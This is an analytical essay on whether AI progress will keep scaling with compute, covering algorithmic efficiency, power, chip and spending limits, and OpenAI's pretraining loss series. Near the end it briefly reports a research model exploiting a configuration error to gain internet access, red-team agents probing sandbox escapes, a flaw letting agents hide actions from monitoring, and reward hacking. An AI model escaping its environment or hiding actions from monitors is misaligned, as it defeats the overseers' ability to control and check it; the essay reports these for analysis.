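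The estimated total gain is very sensitive to small errors in the slopes. Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the transformer and LSTM exponents by up to 25% in either direction while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, and the total gain ranged from 485 to almost 36,000. When they kept the curve's coefficient fixed instead, the range was 17 to 2.16 million, but this is a less reasonable test because it also changes losses that they had measured directly. The scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every case. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that a few innovations dominate than for the figure of 3,360.

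The measured slope may also understate how well LSTMs can scale. Researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers, but hardly anyone has studied how to scale LSTMs. Better settings at larger sizes might make the LSTM curve steeper. Researchers similarly thought SGD, an older method of adjusting parameters, was much worse for transformers until they found settings that made it perform nearly as well as newer methods.

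The experiments also used a single dataset. According to a paper that Forethought cites, some improvements to data become less valuable with scale. In that paper, filtering helps small training runs, but a developer with enough compute does best without it. Scale-dependent algorithms also can't easily explain recent progress that came without much larger training runs. Epoch AI published Ho's view that better data probably explains more of that progress.

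### Whether developers found what they were looking for

Developers may have found methods that suit large machines because they expected to have large machines. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues compare two simple models of progress. The usual one is

capability = A × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Doubling either one doubles capability, so better algorithms can always make up for a lack of compute. In an extreme alternative,

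capability = min(A, T) × T

algorithms help only until they are good enough for the available compute. Suppose T is 10. Raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 20 adds nothing. Doubling T to 20 as well would raise capability to 400.

Cunningham and colleagues consider the evidence conclusive that the usual model is wrong, because past progress favoured large training runs. But they don't conclude that progress has to favour them. Inventors concentrate on whatever is most useful under current conditions, which economists call directed technical change. A developer whose compute grows several-fold every year has little reason to look for methods that work best on small machines. A developer without large machines would have little reason to look for methods that need them, and no way to test them.

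If compute stopped growing, researchers might therefore look for and find different improvements, as university laboratories already do to some extent. This is plausible, but it implies that developers neglected good small-scale methods, and nobody has measured how many such methods exist. Ho asks why researchers haven't already found these methods if they are easy to find. They may have missed them partly because the best-funded researchers were working on something else.

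### If compute stopped growing

If f is constant for most methods, algorithmic progress could continue at nearly its old pace without more compute. A comment on the 2024 study, published by MIT CSAIL, makes this inference and suggests that algorithms could supply most of the progress once spending slows. If better algorithms tripled what a fixed machine could do each year, after five years it would be as useful as a machine 243 times more powerful is with today's methods. But researchers also use compute to run their experiments, so a lack of additional compute could still slow algorithmic progress.

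If the most important methods yield larger efficiency gains as compute grows, a freeze on compute would end both the direct benefit of larger training runs and the growing advantage of existing algorithms over older ones. Using figures from the earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, Forethought calculates that efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 along the actual path of compute, doubling about every 7 months. At a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP, it rose only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to transformers, so progress after that switch would have been much slower still.

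Some evidence suggests faster progress at a fixed, modest level of ability. Karpathy's nanochat, a small language model, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes this roughly 600-fold drop to cheaper hardware (a factor of about 6), better learning algorithms (5), more efficient use of chips (2.5) and better data (8).

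The split is a rough guess by a writer with no experience of training language models, but the total gain without hardware is about 100-fold, or 1.9 times a year, all of it after the transformer. This is the best sign here that progress could continue on fixed hardware, although much of the gain may have come from data, and researchers had growing compute while they developed these methods.

Whether algorithms improve at every scale or mainly at large scale matters for proposals to limit AI development. Forethought discusses a proposal to cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP. If algorithms improve threefold a year at every scale, then after five years developers could do within the cap what now takes 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so governments might also have to restrict research. If most gains depend on scale, the cap would limit progress for longer without such restrictions. But it would then be harder to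 hold algorithms back while training runs keep growing, because a better method becomes more obvious as its advantage grows. On a modern machine, for example, even a clumsy version of the transformer would easily beat an LSTM.

The level at which compute stopped growing would also matter. Forethought suggests that each increase makes new methods feasible, so a freeze at 10³² FLOP might leave far more to discover than one at 10²⁷. Past progress is therefore a poor guide to how much would remain, and estimates based on it could be too high or too low.

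The same uncertainty affects forecasts of a software intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues use data on the effect of more compute to estimate how better algorithms affect capability, which assumes that compute and algorithms are interchangeable. If they aren't, the feedback loop could be weaker than this estimate implies once compute stops growing. Ho argues that earlier forecasts underestimated how fast software had improved, which makes an explosion more likely, but credited researchers with gains that came from larger training runs, which makes it less likely. He expects the lack of compute to matter more, though automated researchers might get around it by building better training data and tasks.

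## How long computing power can keep growing

The third premise is that the compute available to developers will grow by further orders of magnitude. Analysts have predicted an end to this growth since 2018. The fastest trend of the 2010s did end, as they expected, but compute for frontier language models kept growing about fivefold a year. Electric power, chips, construction times and money limit how long that pace can last.

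### Forecasts that growth would soon stop

In July 2018, Carey estimated how long the growth in computing power could last. OpenAI had just reported that compute for the largest projects was growing about tenfold a year. The price of a calculation was falling tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest project would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey started from a cost of about $10 million for AlphaGo Zero. Amazon and Google each had research budgets of around $20 billion, which the trend would reach in about four years. The US government could perhaps spend $200 billion, or 1% of national output, the same share it spent on the Manhattan Project. The trend would reach that limit in five or six years, or up to ten if new chips made compute a thousand times cheaper.

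The trend ended well before anyone reached these limits. If it had lasted until early 2022, the largest run would have used about 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP. DeepMind's Gopher, from December 2021, used about 2,000 times less, and even Grok 4 used less than half of the projected amount. Carey presented his figures as upper bounds, so the early end doesn't contradict them. But he underestimated what companies would spend. According to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), Amazon expects capital expenditure (spending on buildings and equipment) of $220 billion in 2026. That is more than Carey thought the US government could devote to one project, although Amazon's money also pays for warehouses and for data centres that serve customers.

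Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, extended the same trend in more detail. They worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and examined three limits:

- **Cost.** At Google's rental prices, the trend implied a run costing more than $450 million by the end of 2021 and one costing more than the entire yearly output of the United States by June 2026. If compute per dollar doubled every two years, the second date would move only to May 2027.
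- **Chip supply.** They estimated that 35 million AI chips a year went to data centres and that each lasted three years. By the end of 2025, a single run on the trend would have needed all of them for three years.
- **Coordination.** The largest models no longer fitted on one chip. Each copy of Megatron-Turing NLG, a model with 530 billion parameters, occupied 280 chips that constantly had to exchange results. Lohn and Musser thought the resulting traffic jams were arguably the main obstacle to larger models.

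They were right that the trend was unsustainable. They also suspected that the slowdown had begun, because GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the compute the trend predicted. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* similarly reported that demand for the largest models seemed to be slowing.

Their chip estimate was far too high, as they half expected. It included about 28 million Nvidia chips a year, but Nvidia reportedly shipped only 3.76 million to data centres in 2023. With growth this fast, even a tenfold error changes the date by less than a year. Their worry about coordinating so many chips was premature, since OpenAI later trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000.

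Lohn and Musser's larger mistake was to expect that progress would then depend more on better algorithms and specialised applications than on scale. Developers instead kept scaling up, and Grok 4, from 2025, took about 1,600 times as much training compute as GPT-3. We can't infer much about how fast growth will be after a very steep trend from the fact that the trend must end.

### Epoch AI's projection for 2030

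By 2024, some forecasters thought computing power could still grow a lot. CNAS (2024), a Washington research institute, projected that effective compute, which also counts gains from better algorithms, could reach about a million times the amount used for GPT-4. It thought private companies could pay for this without government help.

In the same year, Epoch AI studied whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. Growth at that rate would lead to a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's. Epoch estimated the largest run that each constraint would allow.

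| Constraint | Supply available by 2030 | Largest training run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 million to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data, including images and video | 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays between chips | Not applicable | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

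Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible, and that electrical power would be the first limit and chips the second. The forecast covered what suppliers could support, but not whether developers would pay for it.

So far, growth is roughly on schedule. The largest total on record in mid-2026 was Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and reaching 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2030 would take growth of 3.8 times a year. But Grok 4 came out in 2025, so the known record had stood for about a year.

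Epoch AI's 2025 report *AI in 2030* again found that growth could continue until 2030, when the largest models would use 1,000 times as much compute as those in 2025. It listed investors changing their minds, strict regulation, and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

### Electric power

An H100 chip draws 700 watts, or about 1,700 with its share of cooling, networking and other equipment. In 2024 Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on 16,000 H100s, which needed 27 megawatts, about as much as 23,000 American homes use. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger, but Epoch AI expected chips to do four times as much calculation per watt by 2030, a switch to 8-bit numbers to double that, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts (6,000 megawatts).

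American power stations have a total capacity of about 1,200 gigawatts, so 6 gigawatts is a small share, but getting it all to one place is difficult. In 2024 the nearly 300 data centres in Northern Virginia, the country's largest hub, together had connections for about 5 gigawatts. Gas and solar plants can be built in under two years, but new transmission lines typically take about ten, and a new plant waits about five years on average for a grid connection.

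Developers can avoid some of these delays by generating power on site or by splitting a training run across several sites. A network of data centres across the United States would need about a tenth of a second to combine results after each training step. In 300 days it could complete 240 million steps, enough for a run of about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. With only one modern network switch at each site, bandwidth would limit the run to about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, but companies can add switches and fibre for a small fraction of the cost of the chips.

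The price of electricity is also a minor obstacle. Epoch AI calculated that building and running gas plants for a cluster of H100s would add about 20% to the cost of the hardware. That figure could rise to 40% by 2030, because the price of computing has been falling faster than the power it uses.

New sites are approaching the necessary size. xAI's Colossus in Tennessee, the largest AI supercomputer that Epoch AI knew of in 2025, needed about 300 megawatts. The developer Crusoe aimed for 1.2 gigawatts at its campus in Abilene, Texas, by 2026, and Meta planned a cluster of more than 1.5 gigawatts for late 2029 or 2030. A 6-gigawatt run would still need several such sites.

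### Chips and memory

Factories can make enough of the processors themselves. The 2 million H100s that Epoch AI expected Nvidia to ship in 2024 would have used only about 5% of the relevant production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them. Memory and packaging are scarcer. An AI chip needs stacks of very fast memory beside the processor, and TSMC must join them with specialised equipment, a step called packaging. In 2024 TSMC was more than doubling its packaging capacity, and memory makers had sold nearly all their output until 2026. Epoch AI therefore expected production of AI chips to grow by 30 to 100% a year.

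A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need the equivalent of almost 20 million H100s. Epoch AI's median projection is that one developer could use the equivalent of about 100 million by 2030, but the estimate is very uncertain. The two main constraints are power and chip production. Power may be easier to expand because many companies can build power plants, but few can make advanced chips.

Training compute can grow faster than the supply of chips only for a while. *AI in 2030* projects that the total computing power of leading AI chips will grow 2.3-fold a year. If frontier training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the share of that total used for a single run will roughly double each year. A frontier run used about 2.5% of the total in 2025. If one company can obtain at most 20% of the world's chips, as Epoch AI assumed in 2024, that share can grow eightfold, which would take about three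 years.

Longer training runs would postpone this limit, because they need fewer chips at a time. But once a company reached it, its training compute could grow only as fast as the world's chip supply. At 2.3-fold a year, another tenfold increase would take almost three years, compared with about a year and a half at the earlier pace.

### Delays between processors

More chips can't speed up training without limit, because some steps can't start until others finish. A program divides the training data into batches and updates the model after each one. Within a batch, each layer of the network needs the result of the layer before it. Epoch AI estimated that each layer takes at least 120 microseconds per batch, even on well-connected chips.

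The delay hardly affects current training runs. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses about 18 trillion tokens under the Chinchilla rule. The run would have 300,000 batches if each contained 60 million tokens, a batch size that outsiders have suggested for GPT-4. If the model has 100 layers, each batch takes at least 12 milliseconds, so the delays add up to only about an hour.

These delays grow quickly in larger runs, which have both more batches and more layers. If the number of layers grows as the cube root of the number of parameters, as Epoch AI assumed, the minimum training time grows as C^(2/3), where C is training compute. At 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, the delays alone would add up to about 300 days, close to the nine months that Epoch AI treated as the longest practical run.

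Sending results between servers is slower than sending them within one, which lowers the limit to about 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Larger batches would raise the limit, but beyond a certain size they do little to speed up learning. Even the low end of Epoch AI's range, 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, is about 6,000 times Grok 4's total, so delays between processors are unlikely to stop growth before limits on power or chips do.

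### Longer construction times

In 2025 Epoch AI argued that growth in compute would probably slow soon, even if nothing stopped it, because each round of expansion would take longer. Larger clusters take longer to build, and investors want to see what one generation of models earns before they pay for a much larger one.

| What a developer has to do | Investment in compute | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
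| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Pay for a major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Pay for a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to this lead time. It applied the guess to OpenAI, which probably had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and was increasing its stock 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Longer lead times would delay this to about 2035, reducing average growth to 1.5-fold a year.

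The argument is more convincing than the exact delay it estimates. The same article later uses eight months as the usual increase in lead time and calls four months plausible. Companies can also build faster than normal. xAI finished the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, although such projects typically take one to two years. And investors may commit money before they see returns if they trust other evidence, such as test scores.

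Lead times also limit how fast a developer can expand its total compute. It can still keep increasing its largest training run for a while by giving that run a bigger share of its chips. Epoch AI thought this could sustain fivefold growth for one to two years from 2025. But it would leave less compute for experiments, which could slow the search for better algorithms.

### When a training run would become too expensive

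A training run costs much less than the cluster, because the developer also uses the chips for many other runs. *AI in 2030* projects that the largest clusters of 2030 will cost about $200 billion, close to 1% of US output in 2025, but that developing a single model will cost billions.

Even the smaller figure can't keep growing at recent rates. The table shows how long it would take, starting in 2026, for one training run to cost 1% of the world's yearly output (about $1.3 trillion) and then all of it. The calculation ignores economic growth.

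| Starting cost | Growth in cost per year | Years until 1% of world output | Years until all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion, the upper estimate for GPT-6 Astra | 3.5× | 5.7 | 9.4 |
| $105 million, MIT FutureTech's estimate for 10²⁶ FLOP | 3× | 8.6 | 12.8 |
| $1 billion | 1.6× | 15.6 | 25.6 |

The first row uses Epoch AI's estimate of how fast training costs have grown. The second is consistent with MIT FutureTech's projection that spending on frontier training would pass the world's economic output by 2040 if current growth continued. The last row uses the slower growth rate projected in *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning*, an older study. It projected that the most expensive training run would first cost more than $233 billion in 2040, with a 90% range of 2033 to 2062. With 3.5-fold growth a year, the study's starting cost of $380 million in 2025 would pass $233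 billion around 2030.

Growth in costs therefore has to slow within about a decade, and probably well before that, unless AI makes the world economy grow far faster. If costs started at a tenth of their current level and grew 3.5-fold a year, they would reach the same limit less than two years later.

### Spending in 2026

The four companies that spend most on data centres raised their plans during 2026. Fitzgerald lists their forecasts of capital expenditure for the year:

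| Company | January forecast | October forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | Over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | Over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. If all of that went on computing and each dollar bought 1.5 times as much as the year before, they would have added 2.8 times as much computing power as in the same quarter of 2025. The real figure is less certain because some of the money goes on land, buildings and power equipment.

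Supply problems have delayed a small part of these plans. In October, Microsoft cut its July spending forecast of $175 billion by $5 billion, or less than 3%, because other companies were late in delivering capacity it had ordered.

Paying for the chips has become a bigger concern. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a report based on the *Financial Times*, compares free cash flow, the money a company has left after paying for operations and investments. In the third quarter of 2025, Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion left. A year later they were $45.2 billion short. Of these three companies and Microsoft, only Microsoft still had a surplus.

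The companies are borrowing and selling shares to cover the gap. Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

Investors have become less patient. Love and Soper (2026) reported in *Big tech's $750 billion AI bet faces strain with slowing core growth* that Alphabet's shares had a record fall after its October results, wiping out nearly $500 billion of its market value. Growth in its advertising business had slowed, but the company kept its spending plans. Demand for computing was still strong. Google's cloud sales more than doubled in a year, and Microsoft's grew 48%.

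The outlook for OpenAI is mixed. AWP's *OpenAI schafft interne Umsatzziele nicht* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, no higher than two months before and about 20% below target. The *Journal* attributed much of the shortfall to a slow start for OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2. According to Reuters' *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), the company is on track to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, while it expects revenue to triple to $105 billion. Both reports rely on unnamed sources.

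Other AI companies can still raise large sums. Anthropic raised a record sum of more than $107 billion when it sold shares to the public in November, and investors valued it at around $1.6 trillion in early December. SpaceX plans to invest $278 billion in 2027, about three times its 2026 budget, to expand the Colossus data centres. Bank of America estimates that the largest data-centre operators could together invest up to $1.16 trillion in 2027, which would leave them about $163 billion short of cash.

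That would be nearly 1% of the world's output. An economy can support such spending for a time, but if it doubled every year, it would reach about 8% of output after three years. The 2026 results suggest that further increases will depend more on what AI earns, though they don't show that investment has stopped growing.

### Three possible futures

MIT FutureTech describes three ways this could turn out, depending on how much more compute is needed for transformative AI, meaning AI that greatly speeds up economic growth:

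1. It is only a few orders of magnitude away. Developers reach it with one last burst of spending, and economic growth then pays for more.
2. It takes longer, but better models bring in enough revenue for investment to keep growing fairly quickly. Compute grows more slowly than now, but faster than cheaper chips alone would allow.
3. The next breakthrough is many orders of magnitude away, and larger models don't earn back their cost. Investment slows sharply, and AI developers have to wait decades for hardware to become cheaper.

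In the third future, growth would slow but not stop. If spending on the largest run stayed flat and compute per dollar rose by a factor of 1.4 to 1.5 a year, getting from Grok 4's total to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take 15 to 18 years. The run that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030 would then arrive in the early 2040s. This estimate assumes that chips keep improving at their recent pace.

Current spending fits either of the first two futures. Cloud computing revenue is growing quickly, as the second requires, but investment is growing faster than the companies' cash flow can support. The next few years should help distinguish the second future from the third, because investors will see whether much larger clusters bring in much more revenue. Even if spending slows, transformative AI could still be near, since investors could lose patience shortly before a breakthrough.

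### Pauses in training

Developers can also limit their own use of compute. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026 after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. According to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found. It resumed training on 1 October with internet access barred, and by early December it was selling GPT-6.2.

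A pause this short hardly affects the growth of compute. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a developer that loses a whole month has about 13% less than it would have had. The pause also needn't delay data-centre construction, so the developer can return to more chips than it had before. In October, the four largest data-centre companies gave almost the same spending forecasts as in July.

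Safety problems could still cause longer interruptions. Earlier in 2026, the research groups METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the fixes. A lasting limit, such as the proposed cap on development based on a model's loss, could hold back training even if power, chips and money were available.

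## What further computing power may unlock

The fourth premise is that increasing compute by further orders of magnitude will keep producing unexpected abilities. This combines a forecast about loss with a forecast about abilities, and only the forecast about loss is fairly reliable.

### OpenAI's loss series

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the log-perplexity of its models since GPT-3.5, with a commentary by Pachocki. The company measures it on its own code, which it keeps out of the training data. Raising e to the negative of the log-perplexity gives the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model assigns to the actual next token.

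| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the right token | Ability that Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful reasoning in steps |
| An unnamed later model | 0.76 | 47% | Solving open problems in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown |

OpenAI's researchers had been giving their models unsolved mathematical problems for more than a year. When they switched to the model with a loss of 0.76, it began to solve them one after another. Pachocki thinks a similar jump could come in deep learning research as early as 2027. That field depends more on experiments than mathematics does, but its researchers have also overlooked simple ideas for years.

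*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), fits two straight lines to the loss series. On these lines, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss, although they were nearly three years apart.

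Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI would need five or six months to get there from 0.76 at the 2026 pace, compared with about three years at the earlier pace.

### What caused the fall in 2026

OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and less to AI systems doing research. It also says that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its newest models.

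*gw's Shortform* (2026), by the LessWrong user gw, offers a less dramatic explanation for the steep fall. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026 it finished a model code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming together at once. OpenAI could then train larger models on chips it already had. On this account, the steep fall reflects a backlog of delayed progress, so the pace of 2026 is a poor guide to 2027. The account fits the timing, but gw presents it only as a baseline for judging other explanations.

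Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the fall in loss came from compute. The chart plots loss against dates, and Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same losses plotted against training FLOP. He reads the chart as proof that pretraining still works, which is fair but a weaker claim than saying compute drove the improvement.

Even with the compute figures, the answer would depend on the irreducible loss, which Pachocki says he doesn't know. The table shows how much it matters if methods and data stay the same and the reducible part of the loss falls as a power of compute, with the exponent of 0.154 from the original Chinchilla formula.

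| Assumed irreducible loss | Compute needed to go from 0.91 to 0.76 | Compute needed to go from 0.76 to 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 6× | 3× |
| 0.50 | 19× | 8× |
| 0.65 | 270× | 710× |

The chips that trained GPT-6 Astra could have supplied at most about 100 times GPT-4's compute. If the floor is 0.5 or lower, that compute alone could explain a fall of this size. If it is 0.65, better methods or data must have contributed, and the next step would take a very large increase in compute without further improvements in them. These figures are only illustrations because the exponent comes from ordinary text rather than code.

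Pachocki also argues that as models approach the lowest achievable loss, smaller reductions in loss will bring larger gains in intelligence. That may be true, but it makes his forecast harder to test, because a slower fall in loss would no longer count as evidence that AI progress is slowing.

### Whether the chart can be trusted

According to thezvi, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Thezvi doubts this but considers it possible, partly because OpenAI acknowledges using only a small amount of held-out text.

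The tokenizer may be a source of error, because OpenAI changed it with GPT-4o and it's not clear whether the chart corrects for this. Suppose the old tokenizer splits a file into 1,000 tokens and a model's total loss on it is 910, or 0.91 per token. If the new tokenizer splits the file into 960 longer tokens, an equally good model will have a loss of about 0.95 per token. Without a correction, the chart would therefore understate the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and make the slow years look slower than they were. The tokenizer could not explain the fall during 2026 unless OpenAI changed it again.

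The choice of text may matter more. A developer can lower a model's loss on code by putting more code in the training data, even if the model improves little at anything else. Raschka lists the share of code among the unglamorous choices that can bring gains. Pachocki concedes that, because of their training data, how well GPT-2 and GPT-3 predicted code was a poor guide to their general ability. Researchers who choose training methods by their score on one small dataset will gradually fit those methods to it.

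A second company, Microsoft, has reported a loss far below GPT-4's on this test, which makes a quirk in OpenAI's own records less likely. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on the same code with the same tokenizer and reported a loss of 0.819. Suleyman compared this to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. But Microsoft may also have trained on more code than developers did in 2023, so its result doesn't show that the improvement extends to other kinds of text.

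Comparisons with other companies are harder because their tokenizers differ. Suleyman suggests reporting bits per byte, which divides the total loss by the length of the original file instead of by the number of tokens.

### Reinforcement learning

Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, OpenAI's models improved a great deal while their pretraining loss hardly changed. Most of that improvement came from two other uses of compute, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

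In reinforcement learning, a model might write 16 solutions to one mathematical problem. A program checks the answers, and training makes the steps in correct solutions more likely and the steps in wrong ones less likely. The developer repeats this with very many problems. Most of the compute goes into writing the solutions, so a developer can use more compute by setting more problems, allowing more attempts at each one or letting each attempt run longer.

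A model learns little from each token in reinforcement learning. When it reads 10,000 tokens of text in pretraining, it gets 10,000 corrections, one for each prediction. When it writes a 10,000-token solution in reinforcement learning, it may learn only whether the final answer was right. If every attempt fails, it learns nothing, because there is no success to reinforce.

How much a model gains from reinforcement learning depends on its pretraining. Suppose a model solves a type of problem once in 10,000 attempts. With 16 attempts at each problem, it would solve only about one problem in 600. A better pretrained model that succeeds once in 100 attempts would solve about one in seven, which gives it far more to learn from. Part of the benefit of a larger pretraining run may therefore appear only after reinforcement learning, and that part can't be credited to either stage alone.

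### Longer reasoning

A model can also use more compute each time it answers. At two FLOP per parameter per token, a model with 100 billion parameters needs 2 × 10¹³ FLOP to write a 100-token answer. If it first writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning, it needs about 1,000 times as much. It can use the extra tokens to break the problem into steps, check its results and start again after a mistake.

OpenAI's charts for o1, its first reasoning model, allow a rough comparison between using more compute for reinforcement learning and using more for inference. On a difficult mathematics contest for school students, about 100 times as much inference compute raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%. The line for reinforcement learning was half as steep, so the same gain would take about 10,000 times as much training compute. But a developer pays for training once, and for longer reasoning every time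 someone uses the model.

Both uses make it hard to tell what larger pretraining runs contribute. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports scores that Kaplan published to show this problem. They come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| OpenAI model | Trained to reason at length | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 0.904 | 127 |
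| GPT-4.5 | No | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | Yes | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | Yes | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 was much larger than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher, but training o1 to reason raised its score by 15.5 points. Similarly, three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4o, so pretraining was still helping. But using reinforcement learning to train models to reason was a better use of additional compute at the time, because developers had hardly begun to do it. Once reinforcement learning takes up much of a developer's training budget, the compute spent on it can grow only as fast as the budget does.

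### Abilities in 2025 and 2026

METR measures a model's ability by how long the programming tasks it can complete would take a skilled person. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 and 3 hours for GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached 12 hours, twice GPT-5.2's 6 hours. GPT-5.2 could therefore complete tasks about 90 times as long as GPT-4, although the two models had almost the same pretraining loss.

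The newest of these measurements, for Claude Opus 4.6, is very uncertain. METR's interval runs from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the test, leaving few that could show its limits. Lee also notes that the tasks have clear goals and answers that a program can check, unlike much of people's work.

Data from workplaces suggest slower progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares such tests with records of how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, and finds that models can handle only much shorter tasks in real work. Between June and October 2026, the length of tasks that AI could do inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate also grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. The mathematical results still stand, but they come from a field whose problems are unusually well defined.

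According to 凤凰网, a chart from Anthropic includes unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model has a much lower loss than the earlier ones, and its capability score is well above that of Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released.

METR also studied Anthropic's progress from inside the company. thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI systems doing AI research. If that's right, compute contributed to much of Anthropic's recent progress only indirectly, through the chips that run those systems and their experiments. OpenAI attributes less of its own falling loss to automation. The two companies may differ, or the results may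 differ because one measures capability and the other measures loss.

Whether the pace of progress has doubled also depends on the scale used to measure it. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares loss to human reaction time, which is related to intelligence but not proportional to it. A drop in loss from 0.8 to 0.7 may reflect a larger or smaller gain in capability than a drop from 0.9 to 0.8. According to the essay, different measures can also share the same distortion. METR's task lengths and the Epoch index both appeared to grow faster in 2024, but they rely on tests designed with existing models in mind.

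The record is therefore good evidence that abilities kept growing, but weak evidence of how fast. Pachocki says of the next window, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". His forecast is still useful because he has said on record that something transformative should appear at a stated loss. If OpenAI reaches that loss, 0.68, and little has changed, the fourth premise will look weaker. But he has not defined "transformative", so people may disagree about whether the forecast came true.

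A lower loss does not necessarily cause each new ability. Thezvi accepts that OpenAI's models became much better at mathematics when the loss reached 0.76, but notes that almost everything about them was improving at the same time. To separate the causes, OpenAI would have to take two pretrained models with different losses and give them the same reinforcement learning and the same time to reason.

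### Limits based on loss

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit, based on loss and other measurements, and not go below it until they have better ways to understand and monitor their models. One condition for going lower would be a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a program reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. Developers would then set a second limit with its own conditions, and so on. PYMNTS notes that he did not propose a value for the first limit or a date.

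The case for such a limit follows from the fourth premise. If unforeseen abilities come from pretraining, a developer can't test for all of them beforehand, but it can stop training before the loss reaches a level nobody has explored. A limit on compute would work less well, because better algorithms can reach the same loss with less compute.

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. The main one appears in the table of OpenAI models, where a limit between 0.88 and 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. According to IT之家, Kaplan also warns that developers could manipulate the measure and might respond to a limit on pretraining by relying more on reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, badly designed rewards can teach a model to maximize its score instead of doing what its developers want.

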